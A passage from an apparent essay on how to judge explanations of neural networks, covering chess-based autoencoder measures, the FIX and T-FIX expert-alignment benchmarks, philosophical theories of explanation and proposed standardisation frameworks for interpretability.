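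Rebuilding the board from the units also involves a choice of method, and Karvonen, Wright and colleagues warn that other methods could lead to qualitatively different results. If the rule required a precision of only 0.75, unit C would count too, and the rule would find more knights but also put some on empty squares. The cut-off matters for "can give check", where the best single unit has an F1 score of 0.54 but reconstruction reaches only 0.27, because few units are 95% precise.

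Researchers also have to choose which properties to list. The group found one unit that responds whenever a rook threatens a queen, anywhere on the board. A chess player would easily understand this, but the closest property on the list is whether the player to move can capture the queen, so the unit would score low. The group accepts that its measures are sensitive to researchers' preconceptions.

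### Later uses of the board-game measures

Researchers who study language models have mostly replaced these measures, because English has no equivalent of the board. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) grades over 200 autoencoders on eight measures and mentions board games only as earlier work. Its closest measure to coverage is sparse probing. For a concept with labelled texts, such as positive sentiment, the researchers find the unit whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, then test how well a classifier using only that unit recognises the concept. Another measure tests whether changing a few units can make a model answer that Paris is in Japan while it still answers that people there speak French.

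The two approaches can rank autoencoders differently. In *SAEBench*, a design called Matryoshka, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size, did best on five of the eight measures. But *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which introduced the design, reports no significant difference between it and four other designs on coverage and board reconstruction. This may be because Matryoshka autoencoders are better at handling concepts that contain other concepts, as "mammal" contains "pig", and the positions of chess pieces have little of this structure. If so, results on chess boards may not help much in choosing a design for a language model.

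The measures remain useful for models that play games. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses coverage of the 768 chess properties as a measure of interpretability. *Playing Dumb* (2026) studies Maia-2, a chess model that imitates players of different strengths, and stops training an autoencoder when a similar score no longer improves. The score measures how well the best unit detects each of 93 labelled chess concepts. The paper keeps these concepts separate from the ones in its main experiments, so that it doesn't select and test an autoencoder on the same concepts.

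In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) judge explanations by the rules of Othello instead of the position. They insert an illegal move into a game and try to detect it from how much the model's activations change from one turn to the next. A random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time with raw activations and about 75% with the best of eight kinds of autoencoder, compared with 50% by chance. This test needs a program that can check whether a move is legal, but no list of properties.

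### The FIX benchmark

Few domains have rules as complete as those of chess. No program can calculate which parts of a photograph of an abdomen matter, but a surgeon can say which structures to look for. *The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of expert knowledge to judge explanations in cosmology, psychology and medicine.

Many explanation methods give an importance score to each pixel or word. Surgeons think in terms of organs rather than single pixels, so a readable explanation has to combine pixels into meaningful groups. FIX measures whether a method's groups match the things experts reason about. For each domain, it uses a function ExpertAlign(g, x), developed with experts, that gives a group g of elements of the input x a score between 0 and 1.

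An input element, such as a pixel, then gets the average score of all the groups that contain it, or 0 if no group does. With d elements, the overall score is

FIXScore = (1/d) Σ over elements i of the average of ExpertAlign(g, x) over groups g that contain i.

For example, a pixel in two groups with scores of 0.8 and 0.4 gets their average, 0.6. Averaging over all elements favors methods that cover the whole input over those that report only one good group.

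In two domains, experts' regions are available for each image. For photographs of gallbladder operations, surgeons had marked the liver, the gallbladder and the hepatocystic triangle, a small area that surgeons must identify before they cut anything. For chest X-rays, the regions are 14 anatomical structures such as the heart and the left lung, although a pretrained network drew them because the researchers found no suitable dataset with both structures and diagnoses. In both cases,

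ExpertAlign(g, x) = max over expert regions r of (elements in both g and r) / (elements in g or r).

This is 1 if the group matches a region exactly and 0 if it touches none of them.

The other four domains use a formula in place of marked regions. In the cosmology task, a network looks at a map of the matter in a simulated universe and estimates two numbers, one for how much matter there is and one for how unevenly it is spread. Cosmologists think about such maps in terms of voids, which are large areas with little matter, and clusters, which are dense spots. A pixel counts as void if its value is below 0, and as cluster if its value is more than three standard deviations above 0. Let P_v and P_c be the shares of a group's pixels that are void and cluster, and let

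q_v = P_v / (P_v + P_c) and q_c = P_c / (P_v + P_c).

The rule is then

ExpertAlign = purity × ratio, where ratio = P_v + P_c and purity = ½ (2 + q_v log₂ q_v + q_c log₂ q_c).

A group of 100 pixels might have 60 void pixels, 20 cluster pixels and 20 that are neither. Its ratio is 0.8. With q_v = 0.75 and q_c = 0.25, its purity is ½ (2 − 0.81) ≈ 0.59, so it scores about 0.48. A group with 80 void pixels and 20 that are neither has a purity of 1 and scores 0.80. The researchers say that purity falls to 0 for an even mix of void and cluster pixels, but the formula as printed gives 0.5.

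Under this rule, the score cannot exceed the share of the map that is void or cluster if the groups don't overlap. Overlapping groups can exceed this limit. For example, on a map with 55 void pixels and 45 that are neither void nor cluster, the ideal answer, one group containing all the void pixels, scores 0.55. But 45 groups that each contain all the void pixels and a different one of the other pixels score 55/56 ≈ 0.98, although each group is slightly worse than the ideal one.

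### How common methods scored on FIX

The researchers tested standard ways of grouping pixels, words and measurements, and compared them with random groups and with a single group that contains the entire input:

| Groups | Surgery | Chest X-ray | Mass maps | Supernovae | Politeness | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entire input | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 | 0.015 | 0.607 | 0.010 |
| Random | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 | 0.036 | 0.648 | 0.030 |
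| Best method made for the type of data | 0.364 | 0.342 | 0.559 | 0.056 | 0.685 | 0.118 |
| Clustering | 0.284 | 0.263 | 0.552 | 0.262 | 0.668 | 0.091 |
| Archipelago | 0.327 | 0.215 | 0.554 | 0.257 | 0.677 | 0.053 |

Scores can be compared only within a column, because each domain has its own scoring rule. Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with experts' knowledge. SAM, a large model that divides pictures into objects, did best for surgery, and treating each word as a group did best for text. CRAFT, a method that maps the concepts behind a network's output, scored 0.03 for surgery and 0.40 for mass maps, worse than random groups.

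The first row suggests that the scores need careful reading. In the surgical images, a single group containing the entire picture scored higher than every method, though it singles out nothing, presumably because one of the marked regions usually fills nearly half the picture and a large region is easy to overlap. On the mass maps, every method except CRAFT scored between 0.548 and 0.559, as did the random groups and the entire map, so that column hardly distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. The supernova results are more convincing because clustering scored about seven times as high as random groups.

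### T-FIX and explanations in words

Language models usually produce explanations as sentences rather than groups of pixels. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) adapts the benchmark to text. It drops the chest X-rays and adds two medical tasks: predicting cardiac arrest from a patient's heart trace, and predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from the first two hours of hospital records.

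Each task has 6 to 19 criteria. One for sepsis is that being 65 or over makes a patient more likely to deteriorate quickly. The researchers first had OpenAI's o3 search the literature and propose criteria with citations. Ten experts, including surgeons, astrophysicists and psychologists, then removed wrong criteria, added missing ones and revised the rest. They left about 90% of the proposed criteria unchanged. This could mean that o3 did a good job, or that people are less likely to notice what is missing from a list when they start with a plausible draft. The instructions for adding a new domain make expert review optional, and without it explanations would be judged against a language model's summary of the literature.

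Another language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring in four stages:

1. It breaks the explanation into separate claims and merges those that repeat each other.
2. It discards claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the answer. About 77% of claims survive.
3. For each criterion, it collects all the related claims and judges whether together they match the criterion completely (1), partially (0.5) or not at all (0).
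4. Each claim gets the score of its best-matching criterion. The final score is the average over all claims, with discarded ones counting as 0.

Suppose a model predicts sepsis and its explanation includes a temperature of 39°C, a heart rate of 110, an age of 37 and visible distress. Another criterion on the list requires at least two signs of inflammation, such as a high temperature and a fast heart rate. The temperature and heart rate together meet it, so each of those claims gets 1. The age doesn't match the criterion about older patients, so it gets 0. Distress doesn't appear in the records, so that claim also gets 0. The explanation scores 2/4 = 0.5.

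The researchers at first scored each claim separately, but the experts pointed out that neither a fever nor a fast pulse would then meet the criterion. In the last stage, the researchers take the best match so that a claim that fully meets one criterion doesn't lose credit for being loosely related to another.

Six doctoral students who co-wrote the paper checked the scoring on 35 explanations. They rated the extraction of claims 94% accurate, the filtering and grouping 87%, and the final judgements 92%. They agreed with one another only moderately on the last two, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples each and mostly agreed with the scores, but they found some mistakes. The system gave full marks to the claim that a decline in brightness across all wavelengths confirms a particular type of supernova,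 although many short-lived objects fade in this way. In the cardiac task, a 30-year-old counted as being of "advanced age".

### Results by domain

The table shows the range of scores for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each given a plain request for an answer and a short explanation. The last column shows how well the same models did the task itself.

| Task | Criteria | Alignment with experts | Performance on the task |
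|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 18 | 0.87–0.92 | 27–41% correct |
| Politeness | 19 | 0.83–0.89 | squared error of 0.68–1.05 on a five-point scale |
| Mass maps | 6 | 0.74–0.90 | squared error of 0.035–0.097 |
| Supernovae | 7 | 0.63–0.89 | 4–24% correct |
| Surgery | 9 | 0.54–0.76 | overlap of 0.01–0.29 with the correct regions |
| Cardiac arrest | 10 | 0.32–0.68 | 39–68% correct |
| Sepsis | 9 | 0.36–0.56 | 59–65% correct |

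The models' explanations resembled experts' explanations much more closely in psychology and cosmology than in medicine, where the criteria often require several signs at once or an exact threshold. More elaborate prompts, such as those telling the models to reason step by step or question themselves, didn't consistently help.

On the supernova task, GPT-5-mini's explanations scored 0.89, but it chose the right one of 14 types of object only 19% of the time. The model can evidently mention what astrophysicists look for in a light curve, such as a rapid rise and a slow decline, and still draw the wrong conclusion. Across all tasks, Havaldar and colleagues found little or no correlation between an explanation's score and whether the answer was right. With 100 examples per task, they had an 86% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 but only a 52% chance of detecting one of 0.2, so a weak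 correlation may exist.

The scores also depend on which model is the judge. The researchers repeated three of the tasks with two other judges and found that the rankings were largely consistent. But on the surgery task, GPT-5.2's explanations ranked last of the six when GPT-5-mini was the judge and first when the judge was Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. The choice of judge could therefore change which of two models scores higher on this task.

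### True facts and relevant facts

An explanation can be judged against facts about a board position, such as whether a knight stands on f3. These facts don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they may not matter to the game. Expert criteria describe what a competent person would pay attention to, which is closer to what most readers want from an explanation. But experts can be wrong or disagree, so Havaldar and colleagues let users replace the criteria with their own. Some criteria combine fact and expert judgment. For example, whether there is a pin on a chess board is a fact, but Karvonen, Wright and colleagues put pins on their list because chess players care about them.

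Neither coverage nor reconstruction establishes what the model used to choose its moves. A high reconstruction score means that one can read the board from the activations, but the model might still choose its moves in some other way. Cao and colleagues discuss a model trained on championship Othello games that predicts a continuation after one sequence of moves but rejects it after another sequence leading to the same board. Its games become mostly illegal if someone replaces a few moves with other legal ones. They conclude that a model can predict legal moves and allow almost perfect decoding of the board while probably relying on memorised sequences. There is better evidence that the model trained on random games uses its internal board, but it comes from interventions in which researchers edited that board and changed the model's next move.

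Board-game scores depend on the network, since they drop sharply when its weights are random. The FIXScore formula uses only the input and the groups. The T-FIX score also uses the model's answer and the text of the explanation, but the judge never examines the model's internal workings. Two models that give the same answer for different reasons therefore get the same score if one copies the other's explanation.

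An accurate explanation can score lower on FIX than a false one. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its X-rays. An explanation that highlights only the label scores 0 because it overlaps with no anatomical structure, while a false explanation that highlights exactly the left lung scores the fraction of the image that the lung fills. A radiologist who saw only the lung explanation would have no reason to suspect the network.

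## Why no general standard has been agreed

An explanation that points to the hospital's label on an X-ray scores 0 on FIX, but it would probably do well on a prediction test, since anyone who knows about the label can guess the diagnosis. Two researchers can therefore agree on every fact about a network and still disagree about which explanation of it is better. A general standard would settle such disagreements only if people could apply it without making a new choice for each case.

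### What each proposal leaves open

Every proposal so far leaves something for somebody to choose, and the choice can change the result.

| An explanation is informative if it... | Choice left open | How the choice can change the result | What the chooser has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| rules out models | Background class | A gradient reveals all of an affine function and nothing about an arbitrary differentiable one | What the reader knows about the model |
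| reduces surprise | Reference class | Allowing two more kinds of gate turns a tiny saving into a loss of almost 15 bits | What else the model could have been |
| helps prediction | Reader and test questions | A printout of the weights helps a program but not a person | Who will use the explanation, and on which inputs |
| matches internal causes | Allowed alignment maps | Flexible maps find an algorithm even in random networks | How the network could store information |
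| agrees with experts | Feature map | Without a feature for the fire extinguisher, a useful explanation scores no better than the baseline | What matters in the domain |

Always taking the most inclusive option is still a choice, and usually a bad one. If the background class contains every function, most common local explanations are uninformative. If every invertible alignment map is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets a few mild conditions. If the reader can carry out any computation, no explanation is more informative than a printout of the model.

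Only some of these choices require domain knowledge, though. A bank's engineer can report that a decision tree has at most three levels without knowing anything about lending, but has to understand lending to write a good feature map for loans. So a measure that involves a free choice is not necessarily as case-specific as a list of features. But a choice that requires no domain knowledge can still be hard to defend, as Hilton found with his assumption that AND and OR gates were equally likely.

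### Two explanations of a three-bit model

The standards conflict even for a very small model. One such model takes three bits as input and outputs the first, except that it outputs 0 when the input is 100. Explanation A is "the output is the first bit". Explanation B is "if the first two bits are 1, the output is 1".

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
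| Model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reader with A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reader with B | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 1 | 1 |

There are 2⁸ = 256 functions from three bits to one bit. Explanation B specifies two of the eight outputs, which leaves 2⁶ = 64 possible functions, including the real model. Explanation A leaves only one function, which is the wrong one. A standard that requires explanations to be true therefore accepts only B.

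A does better on a test of prediction. A reader who trusts A is right on 7 of the 8 inputs. A reader with B is right on 2 inputs and has to guess on the other 6, so they can expect to get 2 + 3 = 5 right. A reader with no explanation can expect to get 4 right.

Now suppose that the second bit records whether an applicant is a woman, and the law forbids the bank to use it. A feature map written by a lawyer would ask whether the second bit ever affects the output. It does, because the model outputs 0 on 100 and 1 on 110. A implies that it doesn't, while B at least suggests that it might, so this standard prefers B. (B doesn't deserve much credit for this. The second bit matters in 60 of the 64 functions that B leaves, but also in 240 of the original 256, which is the same proportion. B has taught the reader nothing about this question, but A has misled them.)

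The result of the prediction test also depends on how often each input occurs. If the input 100 occurs half the time and the other seven inputs are equally common, a reader is right 50% of the time with A and 57% of the time with B.

The model's outputs don't determine its internal causes. A network could produce the same outputs by checking that the first bit is 1 and so is the second or the third, or by checking that the first and second bits are 1 or the first and third are. Only the second method includes an internal step that checks exactly the condition in B. To find out which method the network uses, we would have to look inside it with an alignment map.

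We could try to end the dispute by stating A more carefully, as "the output is the first bit on exactly seven of the eight inputs". This version is true and only eight functions fit it, so it now beats B on truth as well as prediction. All eight use the second bit, so it also answers the lawyer's question, but a reader has to work that out, and one in a hurry will probably conclude the opposite. For a large model, somebody would also have to choose a sample of inputs on which to estimate the error rate. More careful wording removes some of the disagreement, but the result still depends on the reader and the choice of inputs.

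### Explanations as answers to questions

Philosophers of science had a similar argument in the twentieth century. Carl Hempel, whose theory of scientific explanation dominated the field for decades, wanted a concept of explanation as independent of its audience as mathematical proof is. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) argued that no such concept exists, because an explanation answers a question and people can use the same words to ask different questions.

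On this account, a why-question has three parts. The topic is the fact to be explained. The contrast class is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind. The relevance relation determines what kind of reason they want. If we ask why Adam ate the apple rather than a pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If we ask why he ate it rather than refusing it, we want to know his motives. If we ask why blood circulates, "because the heart pumps it" and "to carry oxygen to the tissues" are both good answers, and the relevance relation determines whether we want the cause or the purpose. Whether a question arises at all depends on what the questioner and audience already accept.

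In the three-bit model, for example, it makes no sense to ask which explanation is better until we know the contrast. If we ask why the model outputs 1 on 110 but 0 on 010, the answer is the first bit, as in A. If we contrast 110 with 100 instead, the answer is the second bit, which only B includes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a serious objection that Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon raised in 1987. Van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation, they argued, so any truth can explain any other. For example, under a relation of "astral influence", the positions of the planets could explain when a person died. A defender of van Fraassen could reply that current science doesn't recognise astral influence. But then an explanation is little more than whatever current science accepts as one, which doesn't help when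 scientists disagree about whether a theory explains something.

People who study learned models have not agreed on which feature maps an explanation may use. If any map is allowed, a bank can pick one that makes its model look good. Asking experts to write the map prevents the worst abuses, but it doesn't help where experts disagree or where there are none.

Every theory of explanation can accept that our interests determine what we want explained. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a general theory would be threatened by the stronger claim that whether something answers a question still depends on our interests, even after we have specified the question completely.

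Van Fraassen's best-known example for the stronger claim is a tower that casts a shadow. Normally the tower's height explains the shadow's length. But in his story, somebody built the tower to that height so that its shadow would have a certain length, and now the shadow seems to explain the height. Critics reply that the builder's desire for such a shadow explains the height, not the shadow itself. I find this convincing, because the story changes the question without reversing the direction of the explanation.

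Several of the choices in the table also just specify a question. Once we fix what a reader knows, we can prove whether a gradient is informative, and the answer is the same for everyone. We can measure the gain in accuracy once we fix the reader and the test inputs. The feature map similarly specifies what somebody wants to know.

The question "Which algorithm does this network run?" doesn't mention an alignment map, but we can't answer it without choosing one, and different maps can give different answers. Similarly, we have to choose a reference class if we want the surprise of a circuit to be a fact about the circuit and not about some reader's expectations. These two choices are therefore a bigger problem for a general standard than the others.

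### A definition with the audience built in

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) defines an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and some purpose. Under this definition, a model is explainable if it has an accurate representation that the audience can understand and that achieves the purpose.

One paper offers what it calls a globally applicable criterion, partly for the benefit of regulators. The criterion treats a model as a graph of operations. Someone states a hypothesis about what each part of the graph does and gives evidence for it, then does the same for how the parts combine. For example, if one part calculates a risk from age and another calculates a risk from blood pressure, someone still has to establish whether the model adds the two or multiplies them. The model is inherently explainable if valid hypotheses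 can cover every part and every combination.

This procedure is the same for any model, but its results depend on the audience. Evidence counts only if the audience accepts the method behind it, so an explanation could satisfy statisticians but not patients. Merry and colleagues accept this and compare it to peer review, where scientific communities apply different standards.

The criterion also falls short of a general standard of informativeness. It gives a sufficient condition but not a necessary one, so a model that fails it may be explainable in some other way. It tests whether explanations are complete but doesn't rank them. Both explanations of the three-bit model fail, A because it is false and B because it leaves most of the model's behaviour unexplained, so the test doesn't help us choose between them. Merry and colleagues fully explain one model, a formula that doctors in New Zealand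 use for the risk of heart disease.

### A fixed target inside the network

The case for a general standard rests partly on learned models being much easier to examine than most things scientists study. Researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment, and can change any part of the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network contains a unique, idealised explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the representations it learned and the computations it performs on them. If they are right, we could judge any explanation by how closely it matches the idealised one, regardless of who the reader is.

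Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the idealised explanation at the level of the algorithm, above the arithmetic that implements it. It can't be the list of weights, because everybody already has that. Finding the algorithm requires an alignment map between it and the network, and even tiny networks that compute XOR have many perfect interpretations. A network may well have a single idealised explanation, but we don't yet have a general way to measure how close a given explanation comes to it.

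### The invariance theorem

We could instead try to measure how much an explanation compresses the model's behaviour. The obvious difficulty is that the length of a description depends on the language. Algorithmic information theory has a famous partial solution. Write K_U(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program in language U that outputs x. For any two universal programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

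|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for V written in U. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program gives a U program with the same output, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

If x is a billion bits long and the interpreter takes a few thousand, the choice of language hardly matters. But explanations that people can read are short. Suppose we treat A as right with a probability of 7/8 on each input. The remaining surprise in the eight outputs is then 7 × log₂(8/7) + log₂ 8 ≈ 4.35 bits. With B it is 6 bits, because six outputs still have a 50/50 chance of going either way. A is ahead by 1.65 bits, so B has the lower total in any language where stating A takes two more bits than stating B. Interpreters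 usually take hundreds of bits or more, so we can't use the theorem to decide which explanation is better.

The theorem is much more useful when there is a lot of data. If two rules did as well as A and B on a million different inputs to some larger model, the first would save about 200,000 bits more than the second, and no sensible choice of language would reverse that. The theorem therefore supports a general ranking only when the totals are far apart, and they were close for the pattern of NOTs in Hilton's circuit.

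No program can calculate K in general, so researchers have to approximate it, and there are many ways to do so. K also ignores running time, so a program that retrains the entire network counts as an excellent description of it.

### Measures of explanatory power

Some philosophers have tried to measure explanatory power with probabilities alone. In 2011, Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger proposed that the power of a hypothesis h to explain a fact e is

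E(e, h) = (P(h | e) − P(h | not e)) / (P(h | e) + P(h | not e)).

They derived this formula from a few conditions they thought any such measure should meet. By Bayes' theorem, it equals (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the factor by which h multiplies the odds of e. The score ranges from −1 if h rules e out, through 0 if h doesn't change the probability of e, to 1 if h makes e certain.

The formula applies to any subject, including the three-bit model. Here are the scores for three facts about it, if the reader starts by treating every output as a coin toss:

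| Fact to explain | A, taken literally | A, right with probability 7/8 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight outputs | −1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 1 on input 110 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 on input 100 | −1 | −0.75 | 0 |

Even with a single formula, the ranking depends on which fact we ask about and whether we allow A to have exceptions. Schupbach and Sprenger's approach is about as formal as possible, but it still requires these choices, which are similar to van Fraassen's topic and background knowledge.

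Philosophers don't agree on the formula either. In 2012, Vincenzo Crupi and Katya Tentori argued for a different one, which is (P(e | h) − P(e)) / (1 − P(e)) when the hypothesis h makes the fact e more likely. It has the same form as the normalised gain that Mayne and colleagues use for simulatability. Suppose one hypothesis raises the probability of a fact from 50% to 90%, and another raises the probability of a different fact from 10% to 55%. Schupbach and Sprenger's formula gives the two hypotheses scores of 0.80 and 0.83, while Crupi and Tentori's gives them 0.80 and 0.50. Both formulas seem reasonable, but they rank the hypotheses' explanatory power in opposite orders.

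There is some evidence that different people prefer similar kinds of explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which people preferred explanations based on relationships that still hold when circumstances change. In others, people preferred the description of a cause that made the largest difference to the probability of its effect. If such preferences are widespread, a standard could be built on them without asking each audience what it wants. But it would measure what people find explanatory, and people are bad at telling which explanations help them predict what a model will do.

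### Explanatory virtues

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) collect explanatory virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science rather than look for a single formula. These virtues are properties they think make an explanation more likely to be true. Most have a mathematical definition. For example, accuracy is the probability of the data given the explanation, and fruitfulness is the same probability for data that nobody had when the explanation was proposed.

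One of the less familiar virtues is co-explanation, which is how much better an explanation does on all the data together than on each item separately:

co-explanation = log P(all the data | E) − Σ log P(each item | E).

Suppose we know only that a model outputs either the first bit of its input or the opposite of that bit, and that the two are equally likely. Each of its eight outputs is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the outputs have 8 bits of surprise if we take them separately. Together they have only 1 bit, because knowing one output tells us all the others. The co-explanation is the difference, 7 bits.

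An explanation is also supposed to be hard to vary, meaning that no small edit improves its log accuracy minus its complexity. Whether A is hard to vary again depends on the language. Adding "except on 100" to A would remove all 4.35 bits of remaining surprise, but the addition takes 3 bits to name the input, plus something to mark it as an exception. If the marking takes 1 bit, the edit is an improvement and A is not hard to vary, whereas A is hard to vary if it takes 2.

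Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that simplicity can be measured in several ways, which can rank explanations differently. An explanation is more parsimonious if it mentions fewer things, and more concise if its description is shorter. Suppose one sparse autoencoder describes an activation with a single unit out of a million, and another uses two units out of 64. The first description is more parsimonious. But it takes about 20 bits to name one unit in a million and only 11 to name two in 64, so the second is more concise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that switching from parsimony to description length solved several problems with sparse autoencoders, including how many units to use. They consider simplicity one of the most important virtues of an explanation, but say that how to define it for interpretability is still an open question.

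Philosophers also disagree about whether simplicity is evidence of truth. Van Fraassen thought it absurd to suppose the world is more likely to be simple than complicated, and classed simplicity and explanatory power as practical reasons to prefer a theory. For trained networks, the question is at least partly empirical, because training might favour simple functions. If it does, simplicity would be evidence that an explanation of a network is true, even if it isn't evidence of truth in physics.

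The virtues can also conflict, most obviously accuracy and simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recommend looking for explanations that can't be improved on one virtue without getting worse on another. This eliminates some bad explanations but usually leaves many good ones, and the framework has no rule for choosing between them. They use the framework to compare four methods and conclude that compact proofs account for the most virtues. But the ratings are their own judgments, on a three-point scale, of how well each method accounts for each virtue.

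### A unified framework for mechanistic interpretability

The most detailed recent attempt at a common standard is the framework that Barez and colleagues propose in their survey. It has five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness is how well a method's importance scores agree with what happens when someone changes the components.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour the components account for.
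- Stability is whether the findings survive a new random seed, slightly different settings or a paraphrase of the input.
- Causal validity covers whether the components are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, and specific to it.
- Human interpretability includes how much better people predict the model's behaviour or repair its errors with the explanation than without it.

Researchers first have to specify the behaviour they want to explain and what would count as success. They then compare their method with baselines such as random directions in the network, and report all five dimensions along with any failures.

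The framework rejects all three degenerate explanations from the beginning. Repeating the output doesn't help people predict the model on new inputs. An explanation that doesn't depend on the model won't track the effects of changing the model's components. The printout of the weights is complete, stable, necessary and sufficient, but people can't use it. It also isn't specific, since deleting the entire network destroys every behaviour. So general tests can reject bad explanations of any model, even if we can't rank the good ones.

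Ranking the good ones is much harder. Barez and colleagues expect strong methods to do well on all five dimensions, but give no weights for combining them. Even within causal validity, the scores can conflict. In the earlier example, a system copies its input to two units and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. One unit alone has a sufficiency of 1, because it can produce the behaviour without the other, but a necessity of 0, because the behaviour survives without it. Both scores are correct, so an evaluator still has to decide which one matters.

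Many of the formulas also contain choices like the ones in the table. Specificity, for example, is the effect that deleting some components has on the target behaviour, divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If the effect is 0.6 on the target and 0.1 on each of two controls, specificity is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. With four more controls like those, it falls to 0.6/1.2 = 0.5, although the network and the explanation are the same. Stability depends on which paraphrases should make no difference, and deciding that requires knowing what the inputs mean.

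The framework also recommends different measures of the same criterion for different methods. To measure completeness, it recommends reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders but coverage of the behaviour for circuits. A completeness score of 0.8 for a sparse autoencoder may therefore not be comparable to 0.8 for a circuit.

Barez and colleagues accept that their measures aren't uniquely correct, that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, and that a method's results can depend on the task. They call their framework "a starting point for standardisation, not a final answer". I think it is best understood as a standard for reporting. Adopting it would make it harder for researchers to publish hand-picked examples or leave out baselines, and they wouldn't first have to agree on what makes an explanation informative.

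### Not agreed and not possible

Researchers haven't agreed on a general standard. Most of the evidence about this disagreement has little bearing on whether one is possible.

Some of the disagreement is about terminology. When Subhash and colleagues collected the formulas in the literature, they found that almost all of them measured one of four things: robustness, fidelity, complexity, or whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. An earlier review had listed twelve properties. This suggests that researchers could agree on much more just by using the same terms. The disputes over simplicity and explanatory power are about more than terminology. They are still open, but might be settled.

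The negative theorems are also weaker evidence against a general standard than they seem. The results on gradients and SHAP values come from applying a single criterion to many classes of models, and it gives a definite answer for each. Günther and colleagues conjecture that a function can have useful local explanations at every point only if it is already simple. If that is true, it limits which models we can explain in this way, but not how we can judge explanations. The theorem about alignment maps shows that the maps must be restricted somehow, but leaves open whether one restriction could work for every network.

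No measure of informativeness can depend only on the model and the explanation, because an explanation is informative only if readers learn something new from it. Explanation B is informative to most people, but not to somebody who already knew that the model outputs 1 whenever the first two bits are 1. A general standard must therefore account for what the reader already knows, as the criterion of Günther and colleagues does.

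The three-bit example shows that no ranking can always put true explanations above false ones and also always put the explanation that leads to better predictions first, because A and B would each have to rank above the other. A standard could still give up one of these requirements. For example, it could require truth first and then compare gains in prediction, and this rule could apply to every model. Many people would reject that standard because they often need a false formula that predicts accurately, but it would still be coherent.

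A standard can also be useless in a field that can't meet its requirements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the main theories of scientific explanation were meant to fit every science, but some required things that certain sciences can't provide. For example, a theory that bases explanation on laws isn't much help in biology if biology has few laws. Compact proofs have a similar problem because they have worked only on very small networks.

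A standard is still possible if it has a fixed form with blanks for the choices, which everyone who uses it has to fill in publicly. If two groups then reported different gains for the same method, they could check whether they had used different readers or test inputs before arguing about the method. It is fairly clear how to fill in some of the blanks. For example, a bank can find out what its applicants know and which questions they ask. For reference classes and alignment maps, researchers don't yet know what would make one choice better than another.

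## Whether scores on chosen features measure the explanation

Even when researchers agree on a feature map and publish every other choice they made, an explanation's score still depends on the data, the model, the explanation and the map. The score might be high only because the property is easy to guess from the data, or because the people who wrote the map had this kind of explanation in mind. Researchers can test for this by replacing one of the four with something that should score badly and checking whether it does.

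### Properties that are already in the data

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the model. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of these models:

- the model as it was before any training
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
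- the same, but with the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the input and output

As a further control, the trained model was given a new random vector every time a token appeared, even if that token had appeared before.

They graded each autoencoder on how well a language model could describe its units. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a description of a unit from texts that activated it strongly. They then gave Llama texts with some tokens marked, and it judged from the description whether those tokens activated the unit. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance.

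In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control with inconsistent vectors stayed near chance. Random weights did relatively badly only in the smaller models.

Many of the descriptions were accurate. For example, one unit in an untrained network responded to the word "papers" and was correctly described as doing so. Random weights turn the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find the word even if the network has learned nothing about it.

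Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. If p(t) is the share of the activation that falls on token t, the spread is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t).

A unit that responds only to "papers" has a spread of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight words has a spread of 3 bits. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random models. Only the trained models had units that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions. A large spread isn't enough without a good description, because the control with inconsistent vectors also had a large spread.

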